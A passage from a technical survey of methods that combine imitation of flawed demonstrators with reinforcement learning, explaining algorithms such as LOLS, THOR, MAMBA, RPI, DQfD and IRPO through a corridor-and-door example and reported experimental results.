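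AggreVaTe is also demanding for a human demonstrator, who has to take over at random moments and finish the task, often from a bad position. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, instead have the expert say which of two actions is better. Their algorithm queries the expert only when the preference models that still fit the earlier answers differ on the best action. The agent can provably outperform a flawed expert without ever seeing a reward.

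The proof assumes that the expert's answers, though noisy, reflect the true return from taking each action and then letting the expert carry on. At the door, the man must therefore favour going through, even though he always turns back himself. That is plausible if he turns back out of habit, but not if he has no idea what is behind the door. At the start, he would still favour the corridor.

### Scoring the start by the agent's own behaviour

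Once the agent has learned to go through the door, it can test the first step again and finish the attempt itself. The first step is then worth taking, as it is after a second round of offline RL, because the door route takes 4 steps and the corridor takes 10.

For this to happen, the agent must value situations by the results of its own behaviour, and it must have acted for itself at a place the man avoids. AggreVaTe's test at the start doesn't provide that experience, because the man takes over and turns back as soon as the agent reaches the door. An untrained agent might wander to the door while still in control, but a good clone of the man would not go there.

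Half-learned behaviour can mislead the agent as well. If it goes through the door with probability p and otherwise turns back and takes the corridor, the door route takes on average

1 + 3p + 11(1 − p) = 12 − 8p

steps. This beats the corridor only if p is above one quarter. An agent that starts as a near-perfect clone, with p = 0.01, needs 11.92 steps by way of the door, so its own trials teach it to stay away. The less it goes there, the fewer chances it has to learn to go through.

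Longer detours need more rounds of improvement. Suppose the better route led through five doors in a row and the man would turn back at each. The first round would change the agent's behaviour only at the fifth door. Each later round would extend the change back by one door, so the agent wouldn't leave the start by that route until the sixth round. Until then, it would have to keep visiting all five doors.

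### Letting either one finish the attempt

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) combines the two ways of finishing an attempt. Its method, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), runs the agent up to a decision and tries every available action there. After each action, a reference policy finishes the attempt with probability β, and otherwise the agent does. The agent then trains to prefer the actions that led to lower loss.

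If β = 0.5 and the agent has learned to go through the door, the door route averages 8 steps, halfway between 12 and 4. The agent would choose it over the corridor, as it would for any β below 0.75.

The team tested LOLS on parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence through a series of decisions. They used three references. The optimal reference always led to the best parse still possible. The suboptimal reference made the right choice when it was obvious and chose arbitrarily otherwise. The bad reference always chose arbitrarily. The scores give the percentage of words that the trained parser linked to the correct parent word.

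| Reference policy | Reference finishes | Either finishes (LOLS, β = 0.5) | Agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The reference plays no part in the last column, so the spread there, from 86.8 to 87.5, roughly indicates the random variation. By that standard, LOLS lost nothing noticeable when the reference was optimal, and it gained 13.6 points over finishing with the reference alone when the reference was bad. LOLS also did better with a bad reference than the agent did alone, which can't be due to information from the reference.

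LOLS did lose some accuracy in a test of labelling each word's part of speech. With an optimal reference, it got 94.1% right, compared with 95.6% when the reference finished every attempt. Results also depend on whether the agent or the reference makes the choices leading up to the decision being tested. When the bad reference made them in the parsing test, the score with mixed finishing fell from 89.4 to 65.4, because the agent got no practice in the situations its own choices produced.

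These conditions were favourable for testing actions. The program had the correct parse of every training sentence, so it could score any attempt, and it could return to the same decision any number of times. A robot cannot return to an earlier decision in this way, for example to try another grip after dropping a glass.

The guarantee for LOLS combines two comparisons:

β[J(agent) − J(reference)] + (1 − β)G ≤ Tδ

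G is the sum, over the T decisions, of how much the agent could reduce its loss by changing only that decision and then continuing as usual. δ is the average error in the agent's choices. The theorem holds whatever the quality of the reference. If Tδ is small, either the agent roughly matches the reference and has little to gain from any single change, or it beats the reference by enough to offset a larger G.

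This is weaker than it may sound, because an agent that copied the man exactly would match him and so satisfy the inequality with δ = 0. Changing any one decision would not help that agent, since going to the door is useless unless it also goes through it. Researchers call such a policy locally optimal. Even local optimality can be hard to reach. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct tasks in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows as 2^T, or about a million for 20 decisions.

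### A gap that more data cannot close

The error δ doesn't always shrink to zero with training. At the start of the corridor, the best action is to take the corridor if the man finishes the attempt (10 steps) and the door if the agent does (4 steps). The theorem compares the agent with the average of these two, which is 7 steps when β = 0.5. But the agent has to choose before it knows who will finish, and the better choice, the door, takes 8 steps on average. This one-step difference would remain however many trials the agent made.

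Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had noted this themselves. Chang, Brantley and colleagues made it their main criticism of LOLS. They point out that it can promise both to outperform the demonstrator and to be locally optimal only if, for every policy,

|E[max A_d + max A_a] − E[max(A_d + A_a)]| ≤ ε

for some small ε. Here A_d is an action's advantage over the demonstrator's policy, A_a is its advantage over the agent's own, and each maximum is over the available actions. The condition fails when the action that improves on the demonstrator conflicts with the one that improves on the agent. In the corridor, with an agent that has learned to use the door but still sets off down the corridor, the first average at the start is 0 + 6 = 6. The second is 4, for the door, so the gap is 2. (It is twice the earlier figure because this formula adds the two advantages instead of averaging them.)

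D²LOLS fixes this by using the two sources one after the other. It first runs a version of AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds, with the demonstrator finishing attempts, and then switches to RL, with the agent finishing them. In both stages, some attempts begin partway through one of the demonstrator's, so that the agent can practise from useful positions. If every RL update improves the policy, the agent ends up locally optimal and at least as good as the demonstrator, with no condition on the gap.

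Reaching the best possible policy takes more. For the RL stage, Chang, Brantley and colleagues give the bound

return(agent) ≥ return(best policy) − O(T²Cε)

where ε is the improvement still available from a single step, and C measures coverage much as Kumar and colleagues' C* does, but for situations alone. In the corridor it is infinite too, so the bound is useless there. Starting partway along the man's route would not help the agent to find another one.

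In the experiments, the demonstrator, or guide, was a language model trained on example texts, and the agent started as a copy of it. Text suits these methods because a program can return to any word in a sentence and continue differently. In one task, the agent continued film reviews and earned a higher reward for more positive continuations. It scored 0.55 out of 1 before this training, 0.93 with LOLS and 0.97 with D²LOLS. But ordinary RL also scored 0.97, and the LOLS results varied by about 0.05 between training runs. In a task of writing sentences from given words, LOLS scored 16.91 on one measure and D²LOLS scored 16.96. The repair solves the theoretical problem, but these results don't show that the problem mattered much in practice.

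Another test of one-step improvement involved summarising Reddit posts. A separate language model compared each summary with one that people had preferred. The original model won 44.3% of these comparisons, the version of AggreVaTe won 49.0%, and ordinary RL won 54.3%. RL that sometimes began from the guide's partial summaries won 55.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.7-point difference between the two RL methods may be chance. The larger differences fit the theory that one-step improvement can outdo the guide and that an agent using its own values can go further.

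### Imitating first, then practising

An earlier method, LOKI, also switches from imitation to RL, but at a random time. In *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) have the agent imitate for K rounds, asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reaches, and then switch to an RL method that adjusts the policy in small steps. They draw K from a range, with later rounds more likely, and in their experiments the last round was about eight times as likely as the first.

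The reason for drawing K at random is that imitation improves the agent on average over many rounds but not in every round, so any fixed stopping point might catch it at a bad moment. With the random choice, the expected cost at the switch satisfies

E[J(agent at switch)] ≤ J(demonstrator) + Δ

where Δ is small if the agent is able to represent the demonstrator's policy and has enough rounds to learn it. The RL stage then reduces the cost further, apart from losses caused by noisy estimates. In effect, the agent does almost as well as if RL had started from the demonstrator's own policy. The proof assumes a well-behaved imitation loss (strongly convex, in mathematical terms), a total cost that changes smoothly with the policy, and small enough RL steps.

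Cheng, Yan and colleagues tested LOKI on five simulated control tasks, with 25 training runs for each. The demonstrators were RL programs stopped before training was complete. In one walking task, pure imitation took about 15 rounds to reach a level that had taken the demonstrator 100 rounds of RL, but then stopped improving. LOKI learned as quickly at first, overtook the demonstrator, and finally matched an agent that had started RL from the demonstrator's network.

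LOKI stops learning from the man after the switch, so it doesn't need to reconcile his values with its own. But its own learning starts from a copy of his behavior. If that copy would go through the door less than a quarter of the time, small improvements would lead it away from the door, and it could end up taking the corridor permanently.

### Looking several steps ahead

An agent can also keep using the demonstrator's values but look further ahead before relying on them. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) propose THOR, which looks for behaviour that minimises

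cost of the next k steps + demonstrator's expected cost from there

With k = 1, this is AggreVaTe's one-step improvement. With k = 2, the agent can step to the door and through it before the man's values apply, which totals 2 + 2 = 4 steps, and it finds the better route at once. Five doors in a row would require k = 6. If k covers the whole task, the agent is doing ordinary RL.

In practice, the agent practises with a modified reward for each step instead of calculating all the possible sequences. The modified reward is the ordinary reward plus the change in the demonstrator's value. Stepping to the door earns −1 + (−11) − (−10) = −2, and going through earns −1 + (−2) − (−11) = 8. These are the advantages from the lemma. An agent that counts only the next reward calculates a loss of 2, but counting the next two gives a gain of 6.

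Sun, Bagnell and Boots suppose that the demonstrator's estimated values differ from the best possible values by about ε in every situation. They prove that one-step improvement can then fall short of the best policy by an amount of the order of εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In their worst case, the error reverses the order of the two options at every step. If the agent finds the best k-step behaviour in every situation, the shortfall is at most of the order of

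εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

For γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 at k = 1 to about 9.5 at k = 10 and 0.6 at k = 100. But a larger k makes learning harder, because the agent has to work out which of many actions caused a result.

In the THOR paper's own tests, the agent had only value estimates from a trained program's recorded attempts. On four simulated tasks with continuous movements, THOR needed to look ahead over 20% to 30% of the task to do well, while the version that looked only one step ahead learned very little.

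Cheng, Yan and colleagues reported less favourable results. THOR and a simplified LOLS outperformed the demonstrator on a pendulum and a robot arm, but did worse than ordinary RL without a demonstrator on one hopping and two walking tasks. The team attributes this to the estimated values, which were accurate for situations in the demonstrations but could be far off in positions the demonstrator never reached. A walker soon gets into such positions, and they are where the agent most needs accurate estimates to tell whether it has found an improvement.

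### Several demonstrators

Demonstrators who avoid different places can cover what the others miss. Suppose the man has a neighbour who takes a 14-step path around the building but would go through the door if she were standing at it.

| Situation | Man's value | Neighbour's value | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −14 | −10 |
| Door | −11 | −3 | −3 |

An agent that followed whichever person was better in each situation would follow the man from the start and take 10 steps. One step of improvement on the values in the last column would lead the agent to the door instead, because stepping to it is worth −1 − 3 = −4, compared with −10 for the corridor. Neither person would ever go that way from the start.

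Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) build MAMBA on this idea in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*. They prove that an agent does at least as well as every demonstrator if it either follows the best one in each situation or makes a one-step improvement on the highest of their values there. Which method does better depends on the task. MAMBA uses one-step improvement because, when a single demonstrator is best everywhere, it can still improve on that demonstrator.

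For the best policy found in N rounds, the guarantee is

E[return(agent)] ≥ E[highest demonstrator value at the start] + g − e − O(b + √(v/N))

Here g is the gain from one-step improvement, which is never negative, and e is the loss if the agent can't represent the improved policy. The bias and variance of the agent's estimates are b and v. More rounds reduce the effect of the variance but not of the bias, which tends to be worse on longer tasks. MAMBA also has a setting λ that blends look-aheads of different lengths, from one-step improvement at λ = 0 to ordinary RL at λ = 1.

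The demonstrators were partly trained programs in four simulated control tasks. Adding weaker demonstrators often helped the agent learn faster, presumably because each was good in some situations. The benefit was smaller for more complicated bodies, where the agent had to spend many of its trials finding out how good each demonstrator was. In a pole-balancing task with one demonstrator, the one-step version clearly beat the demonstrator but didn't reach the best possible score. Setting λ to 0.9 worked better than the one-step version, and setting it to 0.5 worked worst.

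MAMBA still relies on the demonstrators where the agent has become better than all of them. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) fix this by adding the agent's own policy to the list. The value of a situation becomes

max(V₁, V₂, …, V_K, V_agent)

where V₁ to V_K are the values of the K demonstrators. The agent imitates where a demonstrator is still better and learns from its own results elsewhere. In the corridor, the man alone would then be enough, as long as the agent had at some point gone through the door. Its own value there would be −3, which would replace his −11 and make the first step towards the door worthwhile.

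The method, called RPI, has a guarantee of the same form as MAMBA's, but its starting value can rise as the agent improves. Because value estimates are uncertain, RPI chooses who should finish an attempt by comparing a high estimate for each demonstrator with a low estimate for the agent, so the agent takes over only where it is fairly sure to do better. During training, RPI ignores a demonstrator's estimated value if several separately trained estimates disagree too much.

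Liu, Yoneda and colleagues compared RPI with five other methods, including MAMBA and ordinary RL, on eight simulated tasks with three demonstrators each. RPI scored highest on all eight. On one task it scored 645 with all three demonstrators and less than 600 with any one alone. The agent nearly always imitated at first, then relied increasingly on its own value estimates as it improved. The demonstrators were again trained programs, which, unlike most people, can take over from any position as often as the agent needs.

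## How closely should a practising agent stay to its demonstrations?

RPI's agent copied its demonstrators at first and relied more on its own results as it improved. Most methods that combine demonstrations with practice aim for a similar shift. An agent that starts with random actions may never succeed, and staying close to the demonstrations leads it to situations where it can earn some reward. Once it performs as well as the demonstrator, staying close keeps it repeating the demonstrator's mistakes.

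Dropping the demonstrations as soon as practice begins doesn't always work. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. When they cloned human demonstrations and then switched to ordinary RL, the arm stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts, the same as with cloning alone. Cloning had trained the policy but not the critic, the network that estimates the return from each action, and the critic's poor estimates destroyed the cloned behaviour almost at once.

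### The pull as a penalty

A common way to keep an agent close is to choose a reference policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator, and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the reference policy, so β sets the strength of the pull. In a single situation, an agent with policy π then maximises

Σ π(a)A(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

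where A(a) is the advantage of action a. To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(A(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for π_ref and substituting it into the first expression gives

β ln Z − β KL(π to π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the divergence is smallest when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π\* itself:

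π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) e^(A(s, a)/β)

The agent multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's advantage. The formula still holds over a longer task, provided the advantage also includes the penalties the agent will incur later.

Suppose there are two actions, and the better one has an advantage 1 higher than the other. Its final probability depends on how often the demonstrator took it:

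| Strength of the pull (β) | Shown 10% of the time | Shown 1% of the time | Never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.9% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% |

If the pull toward the reference is weak enough, the agent can learn to favour a good action that was rare in the reference, but no positive β can make it choose an action with a reference probability of zero. A neural network seldom gives exactly zero, but it can give a probability so small that the effect is nearly the same. If the reference probability is one in a million, a β of 0.1 raises it only to about 2%.

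Penalties also add up along a route. Suppose a clone of the man in the corridor would step to the door 1% of the time and, once there, go through it 1% of the time. An agent that always does both incurs a penalty of β ln 100, or 4.6β, for each move. The total penalty is 9.2β and the route saves 6 steps, so the door is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.65. A route through five doors would need six such unlikely moves, so if it also saved 6 steps, β would have to be below a third of that.

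### Choosing the strength

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, prove a limit on how much an agent can gain while it stays close. If a task has H steps and the reward depends only on the situation, the agent's average reward per step differs from the reference policy's by at most

r_max √(2HD)

where r_max is the size of the largest reward and D is the average KL divergence per step. For H = 100, r_max = 1 and D = 0.0002, the agent can gain at most 0.2 per step. (It can lose no more than that either, though a small average loss doesn't make an agent safe.) At D = 0.02 the limit is already 2, which is as far apart as two averages between −1 and 1 can ever be. The agents that Gong and colleagues trained had divergences of 0.06 or more, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the pull holds agents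 back.

Those experiments covered two simulated walking bodies, a robot arm reaching for targets, and a fixed-wing drone that had to hold a given attitude. The scores are returns, except the drone's, which are success rates.

| Strength of the pull | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Arm | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no practice | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16.4% |
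| 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22.5% |
| 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36.2% |
| 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38.3% |

Hopper needed a fairly strong pull. With a weak one, its training became unstable and its average fell below the clone's. The other three did best with a pull 10 to 100 times weaker, although the drone's success rate dropped again, to 26.8%, at a strength of 0.0001. Nobody could have worked out the right strength from the demonstrations alone, because it depends on the size of the rewards and on how easily practice goes wrong.

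### Ranking the demonstrated action first

An older design, DQfD, puts the pull into the estimated values themselves. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, train a network to estimate Q, the return from each action, and add a margin loss at every demonstrated step:

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, the maximum is over all actions, and m(a) is 0 for a_E and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the network assigns the demonstrated action a value at least 0.8 higher than that of any other action. This loss helps at the start because, as in offline RL, the network may greatly overestimate the value of untried actions.

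The margin does harm where the demonstrator was wrong. Suppose the demonstrator took the corridor, but the agent has learned that the corridor is worth −10 and the door route −4. The margin loss in the start state is then (−4 + 0.8) − (−10) = 6.8, and training to reduce it pushes the estimates back towards ranking the corridor above the door route. DQfD never deletes its demonstrations, so this continues throughout training.

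Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve recorded attempts at each by a human player. In the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the same kind of RL without demonstrations in 41 games. That baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the player's best attempt in 14 games and the worst in 29, while pure imitation scored below the player in every game. The margin loss applies only to situations in the recordings, and a slightly different move soon leads to screens the player never saw. This may be why DQfD could still beat the player's best attempt in a third of the games.

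Gao and colleagues removed the separate imitation loss. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic, learns from the rewards in the demonstrations in the same way as from the agent's own trials. Its policy follows the formula above, but with a reference policy that treats all actions alike. The method changes the update to avoid overestimating untried actions. Suppose two actions have equal estimates, and a recorded action turns out better than expected. Ordinary Q-learning raises that action's estimate and may raise the other's too, since one network produces both. The main part of the new update raises the recorded action's estimate and lowers the other's by the same amount. If the recorded action turns out worse than expected, the update does the reverse, so the agent can learn that a demonstrated action was a mistake.

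Gao and colleagues used a grid world with two paths and demonstrated only the longer one. Normalized Actor-Critic and DQfD both copied it at first, as the demonstrations contained no information about the other path. During practice, Normalized Actor-Critic found the shorter path, while DQfD stayed on the longer one. The team also had three non-experts play a racing game, Torcs, for three hours each. DQfD did better early in practice, but Normalized Actor-Critic soon overtook it.

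### Copying only where the demonstrator seems better

Nair and colleagues keep an imitation loss but let the critic switch it off. At each demonstrated step, the program compares the demonstrator's action a with the agent's own choice π(s). The loss is

Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², counting only steps where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

In the corridor, the agent keeps copying the man until it learns to go through the door. Its estimate for the door should then rise to −4, above the corridor's −10, and the loss at that step disappears.

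With this filter, the robot arm stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for cloning and 0% for RL without demonstrations. The arm was rewarded only for a finished stack. Stacking six blocks was much harder, even with a reward for each block. The arm succeeded in 4% of attempts, or 32% if some of its practice began partway through a demonstration, and each figure comes from a single training run. The human demonstrators had discarded more than half of their recordings because they knocked the tower over, so it isn't clear whether the arm or the humans were better at the task.

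Without the imitation loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never succeeded on taller towers. In the four-block task, it added one block and stopped, because trying to add another risked knocking down those already in place. The imitation loss got the arm past that point by pulling it towards the actions of people who kept stacking. The filter mattered less, since removing it slowed learning for three blocks but had mixed results for taller towers.

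The filter depends on the critic's accuracy, which is lowest early in training, when the agent most needs the demonstrations. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) found that the filter did worse in all its tests than an imitation loss that fades gradually. It suggests that this was due to the critic's early errors and the lack of a smooth transition. *SCAPE* (2021) also notes that switching the loss on and off tends to make the updates oscillate. But it prefers the filter to a fading loss, because the right rate of fading isn't known in advance and the agent keeps copying bad actions along with good ones while the loss fades.

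*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance to the comparison, so the agent stops copying an action only if the critic rates the agent's own choice higher by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the agent would keep copying the corridor if the critic's estimate for the door were −9.5, but not if it were −4. The tolerance prevents small errors in the critic's estimates from making the agent discard good demonstrations, but it also makes the agent keep some slightly bad ones.

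### A limit instead of a penalty

A penalty for departing from the demonstrations keeps pulling the agent back towards them even when it has found the best policy. Suppose a dial set to x gives a return of −(x − 3)², and the demonstrator always sets it to 0. With a penalty of x², the agent maximises −(x − 3)² − x² and settles on 1.5, halfway between the demonstration and the best setting. If it only had to stay within 4 of the demonstration, it would choose the best setting, 3. A limit doesn't change the agent's choice when the best setting lies within it, but a tighter limit of 2 would stop the agent at 2.

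Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, therefore start with a tight limit on the agent's distance from the demonstrations and loosen it by a fixed percentage at each update. At 0.2%, one of the rates they tested, the limit doubles in about 350 updates. They measure this distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the situations and actions in two sets of recordings. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the agent does something the demonstrator never did, so a loose enough limit would allow the route through the door.

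The team tested the method on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards, giving the agent one imperfect demonstration per task, recorded from a partly trained program. On the hardest task, which used a four-legged body called Ant, the agent scored 2,646, compared with 1,942 for the demonstration and 968 for imitation alone. Four other ways of combining the demonstration with practice, including a constant penalty and a fading one, scored below zero. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, a fixed limit that was too tight lowered the final score, and one that was too loose gave the agent almost no guidance.

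### Moving the reference

Another option is to keep the pull strong but update the reference, so that the agent's improved policy after each round of practice can become the reference for the next. In the two-action example with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e, or about 2.7. If that action starts with a probability of 1%, it reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. Repeated rounds cannot raise the probability of an action that starts at zero.

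Gong and colleagues prove that if each round's policy becomes the next reference, the remaining gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/(k + 1) after k rounds, apart from errors in the estimated values. Their own method, IRPO, passes on recordings instead of the policy:

1. Clone the current demonstrations.
2. Practise with a KL penalty towards that clone.
3. Record the improved agent, and replace old demonstrations with new ones that score better on some chosen measure.
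4. Start again with a fresh clone of the updated collection.

On the drone, passing on recordings worked better than passing on the policy itself. The team thinks this is because the influence of poor examples is hard to remove from a policy that learned from them early, while a fresh clone is never trained on most of them.

The table compares two rounds of IRPO with three alternatives: a fading penalty, a reference that moves steadily towards the agent's policy, and the best fixed penalty from the earlier experiments.

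| Task | Fading penalty | Drifting reference | Best fixed penalty | IRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,850 | 6,955 | 7,411 | 7,678 |
| Hopper | 2,587 | 2,656 | 2,642 | 3,045 |
| Arm | −9.3 | −7.4 | −2.9 | −5.3 |
| Drone | 30% | 32% | 38% | 54% |

IRPO clearly led on Hopper and the drone. Its lead on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between training runs, and a well-chosen fixed penalty did better on the arm. Gong and colleagues' main comparison gives IRPO a larger advantage because it sets the fixed penalty's strength to 0.1 for the first three tasks. All these methods improved on the clone, but the comparison leaves out the demonstrators' scores.

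A stronger pull toward the demonstrations also worked better when the demonstrations were better. The best strength for the drone was 0.001 in the first round. It was 0.1 in each of the next three rounds, and the success rate reached 72%.

The measure used to choose new demonstrations affects what the agent learns. Keeping the shortest flights raised the drone's success rate to 54% in the second round, compared with 43% when the team applied no measure, but its flights became nearly four times as rough as in the first round. Choosing the smoothest flights avoided most of that roughness and gave a success rate of 42%.

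*Self-Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) continually updates the demonstrations during practice by adding the agent's high-scoring attempts. As in ILDE, the agent earns an imitation reward from a second program, which here learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's earlier behaviour. The task's score arrives only at the end of an attempt, and the method uses it solely to decide which attempts to add. An attempt must beat a threshold, which rises to the fifth-best score so far. When the researchers left the demonstrations unchanged, the agent's final performance stayed at about the demonstrator's level.

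*Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes HYPO, a method that keeps the agent close to a separate guide policy, which itself changes. The guide never acts. It starts by cloning the demonstrator, then learns increasingly from the agent's attempts. The agent practises with a KL penalty for departing from the guide, and this penalty fades over time. The guide's shift towards the agent's attempts depends partly on an assumed share of good actions among them, which the designers set to rise during training. The shift therefore partly follows a schedule, whether or not the agent has improved.

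HYPO learned from demonstrations by partly trained programs and outperformed those programs on four simulated bodies with rare rewards. Practice without demonstrations failed on all four, and a standard imitation method only matched the demonstrators. HYPO also came close to the best possible performance in football and drone simulations.

### When the demonstrations get worse

Agents that can discard their demonstrations or improve on them should be harmed less when the demonstrations are poor. Zhu and colleagues tested their agent with one demonstration at each of three quality levels. Each cell shows the demonstration's score, then the agent's score after a million steps of practice.

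| Task | Best demonstration | Weaker | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,647 → 10,661 | 3,599 → 10,217 | 875 → 9,264 |
| Swimmer | 121 → 309 | 47 → 367 | 34 → 361 |
| Hopper | 1,481 → 3,302 | 665 → 3,814 | 283 → 3,590 |
| Walker | 1,675 → 5,869 | 485 → 4,819 | 256 → 4,575 |

The agent's final score was far higher than its demonstration's in all twelve cases. On Swimmer and Hopper it did better with the weakest demonstration than with the best, so the demonstration may have mainly helped it get started. HYPO's final scores also changed little when its designers varied the number and quality of demonstrations.

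Gao and colleagues deliberately damaged their demonstrations by replacing 30%, 50% or 80% of a trained program's actions with the ones it rated worst as it drove in Torcs. Cloning's performance dropped most, and DQfD's dropped less. Normalized Actor-Critic performed best at every level of damage, as one would expect, since it uses the recorded rewards to tell good actions from bad.

The reward may be flawed too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* by Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), a labeller watches short stretches of the agent's play and suggests a better action for some steps. The agent learns from these corrections through DQfD's margin loss. It also practises to increase a proxy reward, which in the Atari games shows only whether points went up or down. The labellers in the main tests were trained programs.

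With the larger of two sets of corrections, the agent's average score was higher than the labeller's in only one of seven games, Seaquest (1,275 against 1,072). It came close in Boxing, with 61.5 against 66.1, and scored 20,030 against 24,485 in Battlezone. The agent outscored a version of DQfD in all seven games. In Hero, that version scored 17,814, while an agent given no corrections scored 19,414, so pulling an agent towards good advice can still lower its score. When Jiang and colleagues made some of the corrections random in three tasks, the agent still did well with up to about 25% of them random. At 50%, it could do much better than a labeller that acted at random half the time.

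They also collected 500 corrections from people acting as the labeller in Pong. The agent scored 7.8, while a clone trained on the same corrections scored −11.3. The agent also learned to hit the ball with a larger part of the paddle, as people tend to do, whereas a program trained on the score alone used the corner. The game gives no extra points for this, so practising for the score would not have taught it.

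## How much exploration is needed, and when is a trial worth its cost?

An agent has to run trials to find behavior that no demonstrator showed, and these trials take time and may fail. Even flawed demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of trials it needs, because much of what they contain is usually correct.

### What a flawed demonstration saves

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each with two positions. It opens only when all 20 are correct, and it gives no sign of how many are. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so an agent without help may need about a million attempts.

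If the demonstrated combination has one mistake, the agent can open the lock within 20 attempts by changing one switch at a time. With three mistakes, there are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 sets of three switches to change. An agent that doesn't know the number of mistakes can try the demonstrated combination first, then every single change, every pair and every set of three, which takes at most 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 attempts. A demonstration with ten mistakes is no better than a random guess, which also gets ten switches wrong on average.

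Many RL programs explore by randomly departing from their usual choice, which is less efficient. Suppose the agent flips each demonstrated switch with a fixed probability and starts over on every attempt. The table shows the average number of attempts it needs.

| Chance of flipping each switch | One mistake | Three mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | about 19,000 |
| 15% | 146 | about 4,700 |

The best flipping rate equals the demonstrator's error rate, which is 1 in 20 for a demonstration with one mistake and 3 in 20 for a demonstration with three. More exploration therefore helps when the demonstration is poor but wastes attempts when it is good.

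An agent that could ask someone who knows the combination would need only 20 answers. *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (Yan, Boots and Cheng, 2020) cites a proof that, on certain problems, consulting an optimal demonstrator can be exponentially faster than any RL method.

When a demonstration fails, an ordinary RL program does not favor actions close to it, because an attempt with one mistake earns as little reward as one with ten. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for a robot arm that puts pegs into holes. The demonstrations were for one hole, but the new hole had a different shape or position. An agent that follows them exactly keeps failing, learns low values for the demonstrated positions, and starts searching everywhere else.

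Like THOR, their method adds the change in estimated value to the agent's reward. It takes these values from the original task and trains them towards zero far from the demonstrations, so the agent gets more reward for exploring near the demonstrations. This bonus doesn't change which policy is best. In the insertion tasks, the method outperformed other ways of using the mismatched demonstrations.

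### Coverage and the speed of learning

Coverage is the extent to which the recordings include the situations and actions that a better policy would need, even if no one followed that policy from start to finish. Kumar and colleagues' C\* is one measure of coverage for learning without new trials.

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) connects coverage to learning speed for agents that combine recordings with their own trials. Its method, Hy-Q, acts on its current estimates of Q, adds the results to its data, and re-estimates Q from all the data. It keeps giving the recordings substantial weight even as new data accumulates.

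An estimate's error is the amount by which it breaks offline RL's rule, Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′). For a given policy, Song and colleagues define

C = max (total average error where the policy goes) / √(total mean squared error in the recordings)

where the maximum is over all the sets of estimates that the program could learn. C is large if some estimates fit the recordings well but are badly wrong where the policy goes. To come within ε of the best policy's return, Hy-Q needs a number of samples, recorded and new together, that grows as

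C²V²H³d ln(F/δ)/ε²

apart from constants and smaller factors. C here is the best policy's coefficient, V is the largest possible return and H is the number of steps. The number d measures the complexity of the task, F is the number of possible sets of estimates, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Doubling C quadruples the samples needed, as does halving ε.

The proof splits each round into two cases. If the agent's estimates are accurate both in the recordings and in the states it now visits, it does at least about as well as any policy that the recordings cover. If they are inaccurate in the states it visits, those states are unlike the ones it knew, and the new data help correct the estimates. When d is small, this second case can't keep occurring for long. The theorem also assumes that the program can represent the true values and every intermediate estimate.

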